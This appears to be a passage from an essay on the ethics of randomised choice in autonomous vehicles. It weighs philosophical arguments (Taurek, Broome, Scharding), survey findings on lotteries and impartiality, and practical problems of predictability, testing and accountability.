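The entropy term makes the vehicle choose at random. Some philosophers think a random choice between people can be fair, but a fair lottery would need odds chosen for a moral reason. In reinforcement learning, an entropy term is mainly meant to keep a policy trying different actions, not to make its choices fair, and the odds it produces depend on the scale of the harms. At T = 0.01, the vehicle is 2.7 times as likely to drive right beside A as right beside B, but if both harms were a thousand times smaller, the odds would be almost equal.

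In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek considered a drug that can save either one person or five others, as in Foot's example. He said he would toss a coin to give each of the six an equal chance. He argued that nobody suffers the loss of five lives, because each person would lose only their own. This takes the separateness of persons further than Rawls did, because it denies that five deaths are worse than one in any way that should decide whom to save.

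John Broome gave a more moderate argument in *Fairness* (1990). Fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, a lottery at least gives each of them a chance. But Broome thought fairness could be outweighed, so someone who accepts his argument may still save the five.

Broome's condition that the good cannot be divided matters for vehicles because risk often can be divided. The table below compares driving in the middle with tossing a coin to choose one of the two edges. A and B are equally vulnerable here, and each has an expected harm of 0.02 when the vehicle is as close to them as possible.

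| Shape of the harm curves | Harm to each in the middle | Harm to each with a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Convex (exponential, k = 10) | 0.0001 | 0.010 |
| Straight | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Concave (square root) | 0.014 | 0.010 |

With convex curves, the lottery is far worse for both people than sharing the risk. With straight lines, their expected harm is the same either way. With concave curves, the lottery is better for both, and it is fairer than always choosing the same edge, which does the same total harm. The case for the lottery is therefore strongest when minimising total harm leads to an extreme choice and nothing else favours either person.

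Choosing by lottery between groups of different sizes kills more people on average than always saving the larger group. If a car must kill either one person or five, a coin toss kills three on average. Scharding (2020), in *Recognize Everyone's Interests*, considers four rules for such cases, including killing fewer people and protecting passengers, and defends one that recognises the interests of everyone affected. In a summary of an earlier draft, Scharding describes this rule as dividing the risk among everyone exposed to it, so that vehicles will probably, but not automatically, kill fewer people. One natural version would pick one of the six people at random and save that person's group. The five would then have a five-in-six chance of survival and the single person one in six. About 1.7 people would die on average, 0.7 more than if the car always saved the five.

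Many people find lotteries acceptable. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 people in the United States about an empty self-driving car that had to kill either one pedestrian or two. Of these, 67.6% chose to kill the one, but 30.6% wanted the car to choose at random with equal odds. In a laboratory experiment in Germany, students decided whether one person or two would lose the roughly €9 each had just earned. When the losses were real, 46% of the 50 deciders left it to chance, compared with 35% of 52 when the losses were hypothetical. These groups are too small to show that real stakes make lotteries more popular.

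People who choose a lottery may mainly want the car to ignore who the victims are. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that a car can do this without drawing lots. They asked 102 people about choices between two individuals, such as a doctor and a homeless person, and included an impartial option. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when the car would take no action, 67% when it would choose at random, and 61% when it would alternate between the two kinds of victim.

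A lottery can also cause avoidable deaths if it includes every option. In another of Paulo and colleagues' examples, a car will kill a mother and her child unless it swerves, and swerving either way saves one of them. A random draw among all three options would sometimes kill both, so it is worse than choosing either swerve. The designer therefore has to exclude from the draw any option that is worse for somebody and better for nobody than another option.

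Random choice also makes a car harder to predict. A pedestrian can try to jump clear of a car that always brakes in a straight line, but won't know which way to jump if the car might swerve either way. The car would also have to choose once and keep to that choice, since choosing again every tenth of a second would make it weave. Testing becomes harder too, because a dangerous manoeuvre that occurs in 1% of runs of a scenario has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 test runs.

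Bodenschatz and colleagues partly answer worries about accountability. A person who claims to have tossed a coin may have cheated, but a car can record its random draw, and investigators can check the record against the program code to confirm that the draw was not rigged. The manufacturer would still have to explain to the victim's family why a random draw was the right way to decide, and why it had those odds.
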